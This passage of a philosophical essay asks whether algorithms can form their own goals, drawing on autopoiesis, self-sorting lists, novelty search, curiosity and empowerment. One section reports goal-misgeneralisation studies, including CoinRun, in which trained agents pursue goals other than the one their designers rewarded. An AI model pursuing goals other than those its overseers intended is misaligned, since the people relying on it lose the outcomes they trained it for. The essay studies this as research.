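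The homeostat had a fixed mechanism, but nobody specified its eventual behaviour. Ashby did decide how far a magnet could move before its switch was triggered, and this limit determined what the machine was searching for. He compared it with the limits within which an animal has to keep its temperature or blood sugar. The animal didn't choose its limits either, since evolution set them. Someone who agrees with Jonas will answer that an animal dies if its temperature stays outside the limits, while a homeostat whose magnets stay off centre just keeps switching.

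### Numbers that sort themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for unexpected abilities in sorting algorithms, which put lists of numbers in order and are some of the simplest programs that computer science students learn. Normally, a single program compares the numbers and moves them. Zhang and colleagues instead treated each number as a "cell" that follows its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, one of three algorithms they adapted, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.

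They also broke up to three of the 100 cells in a list. Some broken cells could not start a swap but let other cells move them, while others could not move at all. With one broken cell of the first kind, the bubble-sort cells left no errors on average over 100 runs, and with three they left an average of 2.64 cells out of order. The self-sorting lists made fewer errors than the ordinary versions of the same algorithms.

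The study claims that the lists sometimes took detours on the way to being sorted. Zhang and colleagues scored a list by the share of its cells that were larger than the cell to their left. Sometimes the score fell and later rose further than before, which they call delayed gratification and compare to going round an obstacle. They measured the size of the gains relative to the falls before them. In bubble sort, this index averaged 0.24 with no broken cells and 0.37 with three. In insertion sort, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and the third algorithm showed no clear trend. No cell had any information about whether the list was becoming more sorted. The researchers argue that the detours were not random, because two of the algorithms backtracked more when there were more broken cells.

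However, the index is above zero even when there are no broken cells to go round. We can see why from a list of four numbers that bubble sort puts in order with three swaps.

| List | Cells larger than the one to their left | Pairs of numbers in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |

The detours depend on the score that the observer chose. The first swap looks like a step backwards if we count cells that are larger than the one to their left, but like progress if we count every pair in the wrong order, including pairs that are not neighbours. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always removes exactly one such pair, so by this count bubble sort never takes a backward step, even when some cells are broken.

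Levin might accept much of this. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, by Chis-Ciure and Levin, says that observers define the problem spaces living things navigate. It treats claims about a system's cognition as relative to an observer, and says they need to prove useful by leading to new discoveries. By that standard, talk of detours is justified if it helps us predict something about the lists that we would otherwise miss.

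When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed two different algorithms, cells of the same type clustered together during sorting, although no cell could detect another's type. This result doesn't depend on how we score the sorting. For one pair of algorithms, their measure of clustering rose from about 0.5 to a peak of 0.72, compared with 0.65 when both groups followed the same algorithm under different names. They suggest that cells with the more efficient algorithm may reach their places first, and a further experiment gave this some support.

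The instructions led the cells to cluster, although nobody programmed them to do so. That doesn't necessarily make clustering a goal. The case for calling it one would be stronger if the clusters formed again after somebody scattered them halfway through the sort. The cells do keep working towards a sorted list when some of them are broken, but the programmers gave them that goal.

### Whether chance makes the difference

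The homeostat and the sorting cells follow fixed rules, but Noble and Noble think that agency needs to *harness* chance. Their main example is the immune system. When an unfamiliar invader enters the body, some immune cells greatly increase the mutation rate in a small region of their DNA. This produces many different antibodies, and the body uses the ones that fit the invader well enough. Noble and Noble speculate that animals make choices in a similar way. Chance produces new options at every level from single nerve cells to social life, and the animal compares them with the problem it faces. They say that harnessing chance in this way can make a choice both rational and unpredictable.

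They compare life to poker rather than chess, because life's rules may be unclear and each player has to anticipate the others. They say an algorithm can only get as far as "if X then spin the wheel of chance", an instruction that a human put there. They therefore think adding random numbers to a program is not enough. But they say building a machine that harnesses chance as organisms do may be difficult, "while not impossible", so they stop short of claiming that no machine could be an agent.

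Programs already do some of what the paper describes. Turing recommended including a random element in a learning machine. His example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can try 51, 52 and so on, or it can guess at random. The only answer is 81, so the first method finds it on the 31st try, while random guessing with repeats would take 149 tries on average. Turing knew that random guessing is better suited to problems with many solutions. Chance helps some searches and slows others, but it gives a program no special power.

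The clonal selection algorithm, which Leandro de Castro and Fernando Von Zuben published in 2002, imitates the immune system more closely. It makes many copies of the candidate solutions that fit a problem best, changes the copies at random, changes the poorer ones more, and keeps any that improve. The amount of chance thus depends on how well the search is going, and the program compares the results with the problem. The algorithm therefore harnesses chance in Noble and Noble's sense, though on only one or two levels.

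Noble and Noble could reply that the levels matter, and that programmers wrote the program's whole procedure. It isn't clear why more levels would turn a search into agency, and they offer their account partly as speculation. Individual animals didn't invent their immune systems either, but inherited them. It also seems to matter little whether the randomness is genuine. Most programs use *pseudorandom* numbers, which a fixed formula produces from a starting value, so a second run with the same value gives the same results. Replacing the formula with a source of physical noise would make the program unpredictable in principle, but it would usually search about as well as before.

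Even in the immune system, the invader's shape determines which antibodies will fit. The body can produce an antibody that has never existed before, but it is still searching for one that fits that shape.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Training sometimes produces a program that heads for something other than what the programmer rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

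The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the one people trained it for.

An agent can also pick up the coin by accident, which makes the scores harder to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at staying alive. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and also found that the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

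Nobody programmed "run to the right" as a goal or wanted the agent to have it. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favours having descendants, though people tend to care more about things like food and love.

The CoinRun agent's goal is harder to state exactly. The program had two parts, one that chose actions and another that estimated how promising each situation was. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it did so all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the estimate was highest just before the agent went through. The part that chose actions had learned to go right, while the other had learned to give high estimates at the wall, so "the agent's goal" may suggest more unity than the program had.

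A later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), offers better evidence that training can produce consistent preferences that nobody specified. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some learned to find a single object, such as a red cross, while others learned to find one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. Training had not settled what the agents should do in most of these cases. Even so, a single list of scores for each agent, one per object, correctly predicted its more frequent choice for about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

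The agents' earlier training also had a lasting effect. An agent that learned to seek one object and then another often kept favouring features of the first, even when those features no longer brought any reward. Reversing the order of the two stages could change its final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple model of how training affects a few underlying quantities. Preferences therefore depended on both the learning rule and the agent's history, so agents with the same rule developed different preferences.

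### What "alone" leaves out

These results challenge premise 3, but its defender can point to the word "alone". The CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was on the right in every level, not from its instructions alone. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents with the same method and reward, but put the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in only 2 per cent of them made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, so the difference between the two goals came from the levels.

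Changing the training rule can also change the goal an agent learns, even when the programmer's intended goal stays the same. An agent's *regret* is the difference between the reward it gets in a setting and the most it could have got there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that training methods designed to keep the worst regret small were less likely to produce the wrong goal than the usual method of training on randomly varied settings.

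What a program can do also depends on its body, or on whatever it has instead of one. The AI assistant that used a rock to climb the Spire needed a simulated body that could carry one. Turing joked that his child machine would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle. He thought it could still learn if it had some way to communicate with its teacher, and cited Helen Keller as an example of how much education can achieve without sight or hearing.

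If "alone" means without data, a body or surroundings, premise 3 is true, but not only of algorithms. A fox that had never encountered anything would have no reason to go after plums either. If "alone" allows for all of these, the maze agents are evidence against premise 3, at least when "goals" means the particular things an agent heads for. Premise 3 is more plausible as a claim about what counts as success. People chose the reward for the coin, the limits on the homeostat's magnets and the order of the sorted list, whereas nobody had to decide that food would matter to a hungry fox.

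## The argument that only organisms set their own goals

Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology in Vienna, has tried to explain how things can matter to an animal without anybody deciding that they should. This is probably the best available defence of premise 3, that rules alone cannot supply goals that nobody put in. He says organisms differ from algorithms in three ways: they make themselves, their "software" is inseparable from their "hardware", and they live in a world whose problems nobody has defined for them.

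### A cell's first goal

*Autopoiesis* is the continuous making and repair of an organism's own parts by the organism itself. Jaeger illustrates it with a single cell, in which three processes depend on one another:

1. The cell's metabolism turns food into large molecules, such as proteins and the fats in membranes.
2. These molecules fold into their working shapes and join together, which they can do only in the right chemical conditions.
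3. The finished membrane and the proteins in it maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves.

Metabolism needs folded proteins, folding needs the right conditions, and those conditions need a membrane made of molecules that metabolism supplies. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while by melting the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make its own wick.

If this activity stops, the cell falls apart. Jaeger therefore says that the cell's first goal is to go on existing, and that nobody gave it this goal. Other goals follow from this one. Sugar helps a bacterium keep making itself and poison hinders it, so the bacterium does well to swim towards sugar and away from poison. It doesn't need a mind to do this. A program has no first goal from which others could follow. In Jaeger's words, "an algorithm cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

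He points out that we can store a program, delete it and reload it without affecting how well it works. Laboratories also keep bacteria in freezers for years and revive them, so surviving storage can't be the essential difference between programs and organisms. But unlike a reloaded program, a thawed bacterium will die unless it starts maintaining itself again.

Jaeger draws here on Jonas's criticism of the feedback account of purpose. Unlike a torpedo, a bacterium has something at stake, because it may die if it fails to reach food.

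However, staying alive is an odd example of a goal that an organism *sets*. Every organism has it from the start, so it is fixed before the behaviour begins, even though nobody specified it. Going after sugar is only a means to that goal, just as finding a telephone is a means to another goal in Newell and Simon's example. Self-manufacture may explain how something can have a goal of its own, but it has yet to explain how something could form a new one, as a fox cub does when it invents a game with a stick.

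### Whether evolution set the goals

One could object that evolution set organisms' goals much as a programmer sets a program's. *E. coli* swims towards sugar because ancestors that did so left more descendants. Many philosophers of biology explain functions this way. They say the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, extends the idea by proposing that having a goal requires a particular kind of history of learning or selection. If he is right, natural selection gave the bacterium its standards of success roughly as training gives a program its own. Butlin does not use this against Jaeger, because he leaves specifically biological accounts of agency aside.

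Jaeger can answer that natural selection works only on things that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so it can't have given the first cells the goal of continuing to exist. He could add that evolution is not an agent, so a bacterium isn't acting on anyone else's behalf.

This protects the first goal but not the more specific ones. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) say that bacteria evolved the capacity to tell good from bad "purely based on endless runs of trial-and-error in countless generations of ancestors". Jaeger also appeals to natural selection when he discusses organisms that sacrifice themselves. Selection can favour a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder, for example, because her relatives carry many of the same genes. In such cases selection has given an animal a goal that overrides staying alive.

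Suppose that a freak accident assembled a perfect copy of a living bacterium from loose chemicals. Philosophers discuss a similar case about a copy of an adult human, and Butlin accepts that this copy would not be an agent at first, because it has no history. On Jaeger's account, the copied bacterium would presumably have the goal of staying alive as soon as it began making its own parts. That seems more natural, since it would starve without food like any other bacterium. But if a bacterium's goals are its own whatever its history, we can't dismiss a machine's goals merely because a programmer supplied them, so Jaeger has to show that machines lack the right organisation.

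### Machines that maintain themselves

Jaeger intends his second difference, embodiment, to show this. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs and one program can run on many computers. A cell has something like software in its DNA, which specifies the order of the building blocks in its proteins. But some of those proteins are the machinery that reads the DNA, and they work only after folding, which the DNA does not specify. It is as if a program's output included the processor that runs it. Jaeger says that putting a program in a robot doesn't remove the difference, because people still supply the robot's sensors, its motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

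But perhaps people could build a machine that maintained itself. For example, a robot might find its own power, replace its worn parts and make the replacements, including its computer chips, out of scrap.

Jaeger accepts that a computer can simulate much of this. Programs whose operations rewrite their own rules can reproduce the circular pattern in which each part helps to produce the others. But he doubts that such a simulation would be complete, relying on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's argument that no formal model could capture everything a living system might do. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, also defend Rosen's argument, but mention that other researchers have since modelled his central diagram in a computer program. They read Rosen as claiming only that such models would always leave out some behaviour, not that they were impossible.

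For a physical machine to overcome the separation of software from hardware, Jaeger says, its algorithm would have to generate its own hardware "according to its own intrinsic goals". That would require an architecture nobody has yet described and materials much more adaptable than those engineers have now. He doubts that anyone will manage it soon, if at all.

Some of these obstacles are practical, but the demand for intrinsic goals is circular. Jaeger derives a cell's first goal from its self-manufacture, but apparently requires a machine to have its own goals before its self-manufacture counts. If the robot made and repaired all its parts, and fell apart when it failed to, his account should give it the goal of continuing to exist. He comes close to accepting this when he predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human abilities, would come from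 a biological laboratory if anyone created it. Roli and colleagues likewise suggest building computers or robots from living cells. So the argument leaves room for artificial agents, and its real target is software that could run on any suitable computer. A self-making robot would not refute premise 3, since its goals would not come from rules *alone*, but engineers could get around the premise by building one.

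### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger takes the third difference, between small and large worlds, from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every possibility is defined in advance. The rules of draughts, for example, define every position, every legal move and what counts as winning. The hungry fox entering a strange valley is in a large world, where not everything is defined in advance, and the fox isn't told whether the wind, a fence or the colour of the plums will matter.

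Jaeger and colleagues use the term *relevance realization* for the task of working out what matters before there is a defined problem to solve. What matters depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. To a paramecium, a single-celled creature, water is like thick syrup, which it has to drill through. A porpoise in the same water hardly notices the thickness, but it needs a streamlined shape.

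They give several reasons why no algorithm could do all of this. Nobody can list every feature that might turn out to matter, and the relevant ones share no single property by which a program could recognise them. We also can't generally work out one relevant feature from another. If we treat choosing the relevant features as a search problem, we must first decide what to search. That decision also depends on what is relevant, so it needs its own search, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't solve this, because an agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can pick the right rule.

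The regress is much like the one about the signpost and has a similar answer. It starts only if every decision about relevance requires an earlier decision. A bacterium stops it with sensors that it did not choose, which detect certain chemicals. Jaeger and colleagues call its responses evolved habits and say they have very little flexibility. Some of these habits are not very accurate, since *E. coli* also approaches chemicals it cannot use. A program can stop the regress in the same way, with sensors that engineers chose or habits it acquired in training.

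They would answer that the program's habits don't count, because the program has nothing at stake and so nothing is relevant to it. But then the argument depends on their earlier claims about self-manufacture and gives no independent reason to accept premise 3. They describe existing theories of how a system might weigh what matters, by dividing its effort between competing goals or giving less weight to unreliable signals. They accept that these theories are useful, and complain mainly that the theories take the system's goals as given.

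It is also doubtful that every program is confined to a small world. According to Jaeger, an algorithm's model of the world *is* its world, which is true of a program that plays draughts. But Roli and colleagues themselves describe a four-legged robot that learns to walk by responding to the forces on its legs. The ground is not part of the robot's program, and if the ground gives way, the robot may fall over even if its model predicted otherwise. The robot detects the ground only through sensors that people designed, but a fox also detects only what its senses can pick up. The remaining difference is that the fox grew its own eyes and nose, which is again a matter of embodiment.

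### New uses for an engine block

James Gibson, who doubted that animals consult an inner map, also introduced the idea of an *affordance*, an opportunity or obstacle that a thing offers to a particular agent. A stair offers a person a way up but is a wall to a beetle. Roli and colleagues are interested in how agents discover new affordances, as when somebody stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape. Their argument runs roughly like this:

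- A. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
- B. An algorithm works only with possibilities that somebody defined in advance, or that follow logically from those.
- C. So an algorithm cannot discover a truly new use.
- D. Organisms can.
- E. So organisms do some things that no algorithm could do.

The argument matters for premise 3 because new uses for objects suggest new goals. Someone who discovers that a heavy object cracks coconuts may decide to start a coconut business. On this account, an organism's goals, possible actions and affordances keep changing one another, so if an algorithm cannot find new affordances, it cannot get new goals this way. Unlike the argument from self-manufacture, this one implies that programs will be unable to do something we can watch animals do.

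To support A, they consider a car's engine block. It can drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a holder for wine bottles or, with its sharp corners, a tool for cracking coconuts. We cannot deduce one of these uses from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so someone who knew the block only as a paperweight might never have noticed that its corners were hard and sharp. They call the uses *indefinite*, meaning that nobody can know in advance what the uses are or how many there are, whether or not the number is infinite.

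They grant that a planning program could find that the block can be used to break coconuts if it already had three pieces of information: that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. Without this information, no amount of data on how well the block holds down paper would lead the program to that use.

A program does not need a list of uses, however, if it has a general description of how objects behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coconut shell breaks at a pressure of 20 newtons per square millimetre, and that the robot can bring a coconut down with a force of 2,000 newtons. Pressure is force divided by contact area.

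| Part of the block | Area of contact | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat side | 1,000 mm² | 2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2 N/mm² | The shell holds |
| Corner | 50 mm² | 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 N/mm² | The shell breaks |

A program that worked this out for every object in a room would find the use for cracking coconuts, and perhaps a few other uses, although nobody had entered them.

Roli and colleagues would reply that the use was already implicit in the description, so the program didn't discover anything new. This reply makes B easier to defend but D harder. They cite New Caledonian crows, which solve complicated problems by improvising with tools. But a crow's success is also implicit in the physics of its tools and in what the crow can see and do. If the crow's discovery still counts as new, the program's should too.

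They have a better point, which is that every description probably leaves something out. A set of Lego bricks allows an enormous number of combinations, but the way the bricks fit together determines all of them. If we add sticky tape and a knife, we can join and cut the bricks in ways that no list of parts and connections covers. A program could allow for cutting by describing the plastic in finer detail, but that description might leave out that plastic melts.

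Even so, C does not follow. Even if every description leaves out some use, there may be no single use that every description leaves out. Roli and colleagues in effect admit this when they say that we can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour that does not yet fit.

They compare their argument to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer can list leaves some truths unprovable. The comparison also helps their opponents. A program can mechanically write down one of the truths that a given set of axioms can't prove, add it as a new axiom, and repeat the process. It will never reach every truth about numbers, but each round adds a new one. In the same way, a procedure could keep finding new uses even if no procedure could find them all, and organisms don't find them all either.

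To reach E, they would have to show that no algorithm can do the extending. They come closest with the example of a robot whose goal is to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. By moving about at random, the robot may bump into the block and discover that the block is hard and sharp. But it may also discover that it can push the block to the left, and it cannot tell which discovery will be useful. If the task takes several steps and no single step brings visible progress, the robot can succeed only by luck.

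This is a real difficulty, since ten possible moves at each step give 1,000 sequences of three moves and a million of six. That makes blind search slow, but success is still possible, and a program need not search blindly. It could use records of what hard things did to soft ones before, or start with whatever it has not yet tried.

Nobody had told the AI assistant on the simulated island that a rock would help it climb the Spire. Roli and colleagues could say that the model behind the assistant had learned from human writing, which often describes people standing on rocks. But someone who mends a ceiling with duct tape has usually seen duct tape used before, too. If improvising means what people ordinarily do with the things around them, the claim that algorithms can't improvise looks false.

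They also consider the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody told it to look for. They answer that people still choose the variables in the data and the score that the program is trained to improve. The point about variables is weak, because a camera that supplies a program with brightness values doesn't determine that the program will learn to recognise corners, just as the cells in an animal's eye don't determine which objects it will learn to recognise. The point about the score is stronger, because whoever chooses the score decides what counts as success.

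They acknowledge that perhaps no experiment could distinguish a real agent from a sufficiently good imitation, but reply that their account explains more, since the same organisation that gives organisms goals also explains how organisms repair themselves. That is a reason to prefer their account as a theory of organisms, but it gives no reason to think that a program could not match what organisms do.

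### Agency without self-manufacture

Butlin thinks reinforcement learning is enough for a minimal kind of agency. He compares two programs, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives the correct label after each picture, and its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, and each of its moves affects what appears on the screen afterwards. It can learn to make a move that scores no points now but makes points available later.

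On Butlin's account, an agent has learned to act as it does *because* such actions lead to success later on. DQN is an agent by this standard, but AlexNet is not. The corridor program is also an agent, because it learned to move right from A, which loses a point, on the way to the food. A program trained only to copy DQN's moves might play identically, but Butlin would not call it an agent, because its training rewarded matching the right answer regardless of what each move led to.

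Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, and even some freedom to choose between tasks without direct human intervention. But he says that they always act on behalf of a person or an organisation, and he wants people to stop using the term "AI agent". This disagreement is partly about the word "agent". Butlin gives a clear reason for treating DQN differently from AlexNet, whereas Jaeger's account does not, since neither program makes itself. But people decided that the score would count as success for DQN, so DQN is not an example of a program forming a goal in the sense that premise 3 requires.

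Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) argue in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* that a bacterium follows rules as much as a program does, because its state and the physical forces acting on it completely determine what it does. If beings to whom things matter evolved from such organisms, rule-following can't be what prevents a program from becoming such a being.

Botelho and colleagues also describe a program that starts with no notion of goals and acquires one by observing its own behaviour. It records facts, such as that block A is on block B, together with the actions it takes. From these it works out what its behaviour tends to bring about, what each action requires and which steps must come first. It can then explain a move by what the move contributed. This falls short of forming a goal, because the program only describes where its behaviour was already heading. They acknowledge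 that a system can interpret its behaviour in terms of goals that don't drive it, and they leave aside whether anything could *feel* important to such a program.

Roli and colleagues think that organisms are less passive than this suggests. They say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, even if chance plays a part, whereas an organism's actions come partly from its own internal organisation. But two copies of the corridor program with different histories may respond differently in the same square, because they have stored different estimates. If we count a program's whole history among its inputs, we should do the same for the bacterium. Jaeger and colleagues don't claim that organisms escape the laws of physics, and unlike Noble and Noble, they don't make chance central to agency. So the bacterium still differs from the program because it makes itself, not because it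 is free of rules.

### How strong the claim is in 2026

The claim that no algorithm could set its own goals is much stronger than the claim that current AI systems do not, and Jaeger makes claims of both kinds. In one paper, he says that AGI is extremely unlikely within the present approach to AI research, but also that no purely algorithmic system could be a true agent, even with a robot body. In a later paper, Jaeger and colleagues say that algorithms cannot *completely* capture how organisms determine what is relevant, though they can approximate parts of it.

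The claim about current systems is easy to defend if it means that none of them makes and maintains itself, since people supply the hardware and design the training. It is harder to defend if it means that they never acquire aims that nobody chose, because the agents in Brown and Young's mazes acquired preferences that their training had not specified. The claim that no algorithm could set its own goals depends on either the affordance argument, which doesn't establish it, or a definition of goals that limits them to things that make themselves. That definition may be reasonable, but someone who holds the goal-achieving view doesn't have to accept it.

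*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) starts from much the same theory of self-manufacture as Jaeger but reaches a less absolute conclusion. It agrees that the purposes of ordinary artifacts come from outside and those of organisms from within, but says that this difference alone does not separate every organism from every possible machine. It warns against treating agency as an unexplained property of life, and proposes signs by which researchers could test for it in cells, groups of cells and artificial systems. A review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* on López-Díaz's website points out that the case against computation assumes classical computers, and suggests that unconventional designs might handle relevance and still count as computing.

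Other philosophers define agency without requiring self-manufacture. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent as something that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways, a definition meant to include artificial systems.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also distinguish four properties that the argument for premise 3 tends to conflate. *Autonomy* means that a system regenerates the parts that keep it organised, and *goal-directedness* means that its activity tends to keep it viable. *Agency* requires it to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. *Open-endedness* requires it also to rebuild what it measures, how it acts and the norms that determine what will count as faring well or badly. Open-endedness is the closest of these to forming a goal. A bacterium that lives by inherited habits could be autonomous and goal-directed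 without being open-ended, so even a machine that made itself might have to acquire the ability to form new goals.

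## Algorithms that search without being given a target

Researchers can test premise 3 of the goal-seeking argument, that rules alone cannot supply goals nobody put in, by writing a program that searches without specifying what it should search for. If the premise is right, the program should either wander uselessly or turn out to be searching for something its programmers chose. Several such programs exist, and some get much better results than wandering would.

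### Novelty search

A program that earns a higher score for every step towards its objective can fail when the only way to succeed begins with a step away from it, because the score leads the search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems *deceptive* and give the example of a woven finger trap. Someone with a finger stuck in each end gets free by pushing the fingers together, although that seems to trap them more firmly.

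Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a program for doing something that earlier ones have not done. They tried it on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm copies the networks with the highest scores and changes the copies at random. The scoring has four steps:

1. *Behaviour measure.* A robot runs in the maze for a fixed time. The algorithm records where it ends up and ignores how it got there.
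2. *Novelty score.* The algorithm finds the k nearest spots where other robots have ended up, either in the current population or in an archive of earlier ones, and averages the distances to them.
3. *Archive.* If the score is above a set threshold, the new spot goes into the archive, so later robots gain little by ending there again.
4. *Selection.* The networks with the highest scores produce the next ones, and the cycle repeats.

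In symbols, the novelty of a spot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest spots μᵢ

In the maze, "dist" is the squared straight-line distance. As an invented example, suppose k is 2. Robot P ends up in a frequently visited dead end close to the exit, while robot Q ends up in a corridor that few robots have visited.

| | Distance to the exit | Distances to the two nearest earlier spots | Novelty score |
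|---|---|---|---|
| Robot P | 2 m | 1 m and 2 m | (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5 |
| Robot Q | 9 m | 3 m and 4 m | (9 + 16) ÷ 2 = 12.5 |

Novelty search breeds from Q, whereas a search that rewards closeness to the exit would breed from P. The novelty score does not depend on the exit. The program checks whether each robot has reached the exit only to know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley used two mazes with dead ends that lead towards the exit. In the harder one, robots have to move far away from the exit before they can reach it. The researchers ran three versions of the search 40 times in each maze, and the table shows how many runs produced a successful robot.

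| What the score rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Ending somewhere new | 40 | 39 |
| Ending close to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 | 4 |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the exit was no better than giving them random scores. Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot, which learned to walk further than when distance was the objective. Under novelty search, the robot first earns points by falling over in new ways, and once it runs out of those, it can only do something new by staying on its feet.

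### What the walls and the measure contribute

Novelty search got a lot of help from the maze's outer walls. Lehman and Stanley removed two of them from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search for the exit succeeded in 2. A robot in the enclosed maze soon runs out of new places unless it learns to get round walls, but in the open maze it can always end up somewhere new by driving off at a slightly different angle.

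Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is measured. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure "must be fitted to the domain", and they recorded final positions because the task was to reach a particular place. When they recorded only each robot's distance from the exit, robots in quite different parts of the maze counted as doing the same thing, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Other changes mattered less. Recording 200 points along each robot's path made no significant difference, and dividing the maze into just 16 squares made the search about three times slower but still far better than the search for the exit. The robots also had sensors that showed the direction of the exit, so the networks had some information about the exit even though the score didn't include any.

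Novelty search turned out to be a good way of finding a robot that could reach the exit, which the experimenters had already decided would count as success. The algorithm did not develop a new goal, because it rewarded novelty throughout. The experiment still shows that a search can reach something difficult without aiming at it, and that aiming at it can even get in the way.

### Curiosity and the noisy screen

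Tolman's rats learned the layout of their maze before they found any food in it, possibly out of curiosity. Engineers have given programs a similar drive, called *intrinsic motivation*, to explore or learn in a way that does not depend on reward for an outside task. Unlike novelty search, which compares many robots over many generations, intrinsic motivation guides a program's exploration during its own lifetime.

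In the most common version, the program predicts what it will observe after each action and receives a reward equal to the size of its mistake. As it explores a place, its predictions improve and the reward there shrinks, so it moves on. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained a program this way on the video game Super Mario Bros., without using the game's score. It learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first level.

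To get that far, Mario has to avoid dying, though nobody had rewarded the program for that. A 2018 study by Yuri Burda and colleagues, including Pathak, suggests why curious programs learn to survive in games like this. Dying sends the player back to the beginning, where the program can already predict what will happen, so it learns to stay alive to reach situations it can't yet predict. This reverses Jaeger's account of the cell, in which staying alive is the first goal and everything else serves it.

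Unpredictable noise defeats this kind of curiosity. Suppose a screen in the maze shows 0 or 1 at random. The program's best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of (0.5)² = 0.25 every time. Its errors everywhere else in the maze eventually fall to zero, so the screen becomes the only remaining source of curiosity reward and the program has no reason to leave it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues demonstrated it by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Agents with the television learned much more slowly to reach the reward at the end of the maze.

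One repair, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. The random screen then gives no reward because the error stays at 0.25, while something learnable gives a reward for as long as the program is getting better at predicting it. Improvement is hard to measure, though. A person learning a language may hear only noise for weeks before words begin to stand out, and a program that stopped when its predictions were no longer improving would never reach that stage.

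A curious program finds targets using a fixed criterion. The things that meet the criterion change as the program learns, so an observer could easily think it was developing new interests. The noisy screen shows that it isn't, because the program can't decide that the screen isn't worth watching. Changing the formula can fix this, but a programmer has to do it.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different drive called *empowerment*. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its choice of actions can transmit to its later observations. We can think of the agent as sending a message to its future self through its actions.

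Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. On open floor, the four moves lead to four different squares, so its future self can tell from its position which move it made. Picking out one of four equally likely possibilities takes two yes-or-no questions, so the message carries 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it is. Its future self can't tell those two apart, so there are only three distinct results. When chance plays no part, we can calculate empowerment from the number of distinct results:

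empowerment = log₂(number of distinct results)

For the corner this gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. We can also look two moves ahead.

| Where the agent starts | One move | Two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 results, 2 bits | 9 results, 3.17 bits |
| Against a wall, far from any corner | 4 results, 2 bits | 9 results, 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 results, 1.58 bits | 6 results, 2.58 bits |

An agent that prefers more empowerment will therefore leave the corner. A single wall doesn't reduce its empowerment, because bumping into the wall and staying put is still a distinct outcome. If actions have partly random effects, the calculation is harder, because it has to allow for the chance that two different moves lead to the same place. A flickering screen that the agent can't influence adds no empowerment, so the agent avoids the simplest form of the noisy-TV problem.

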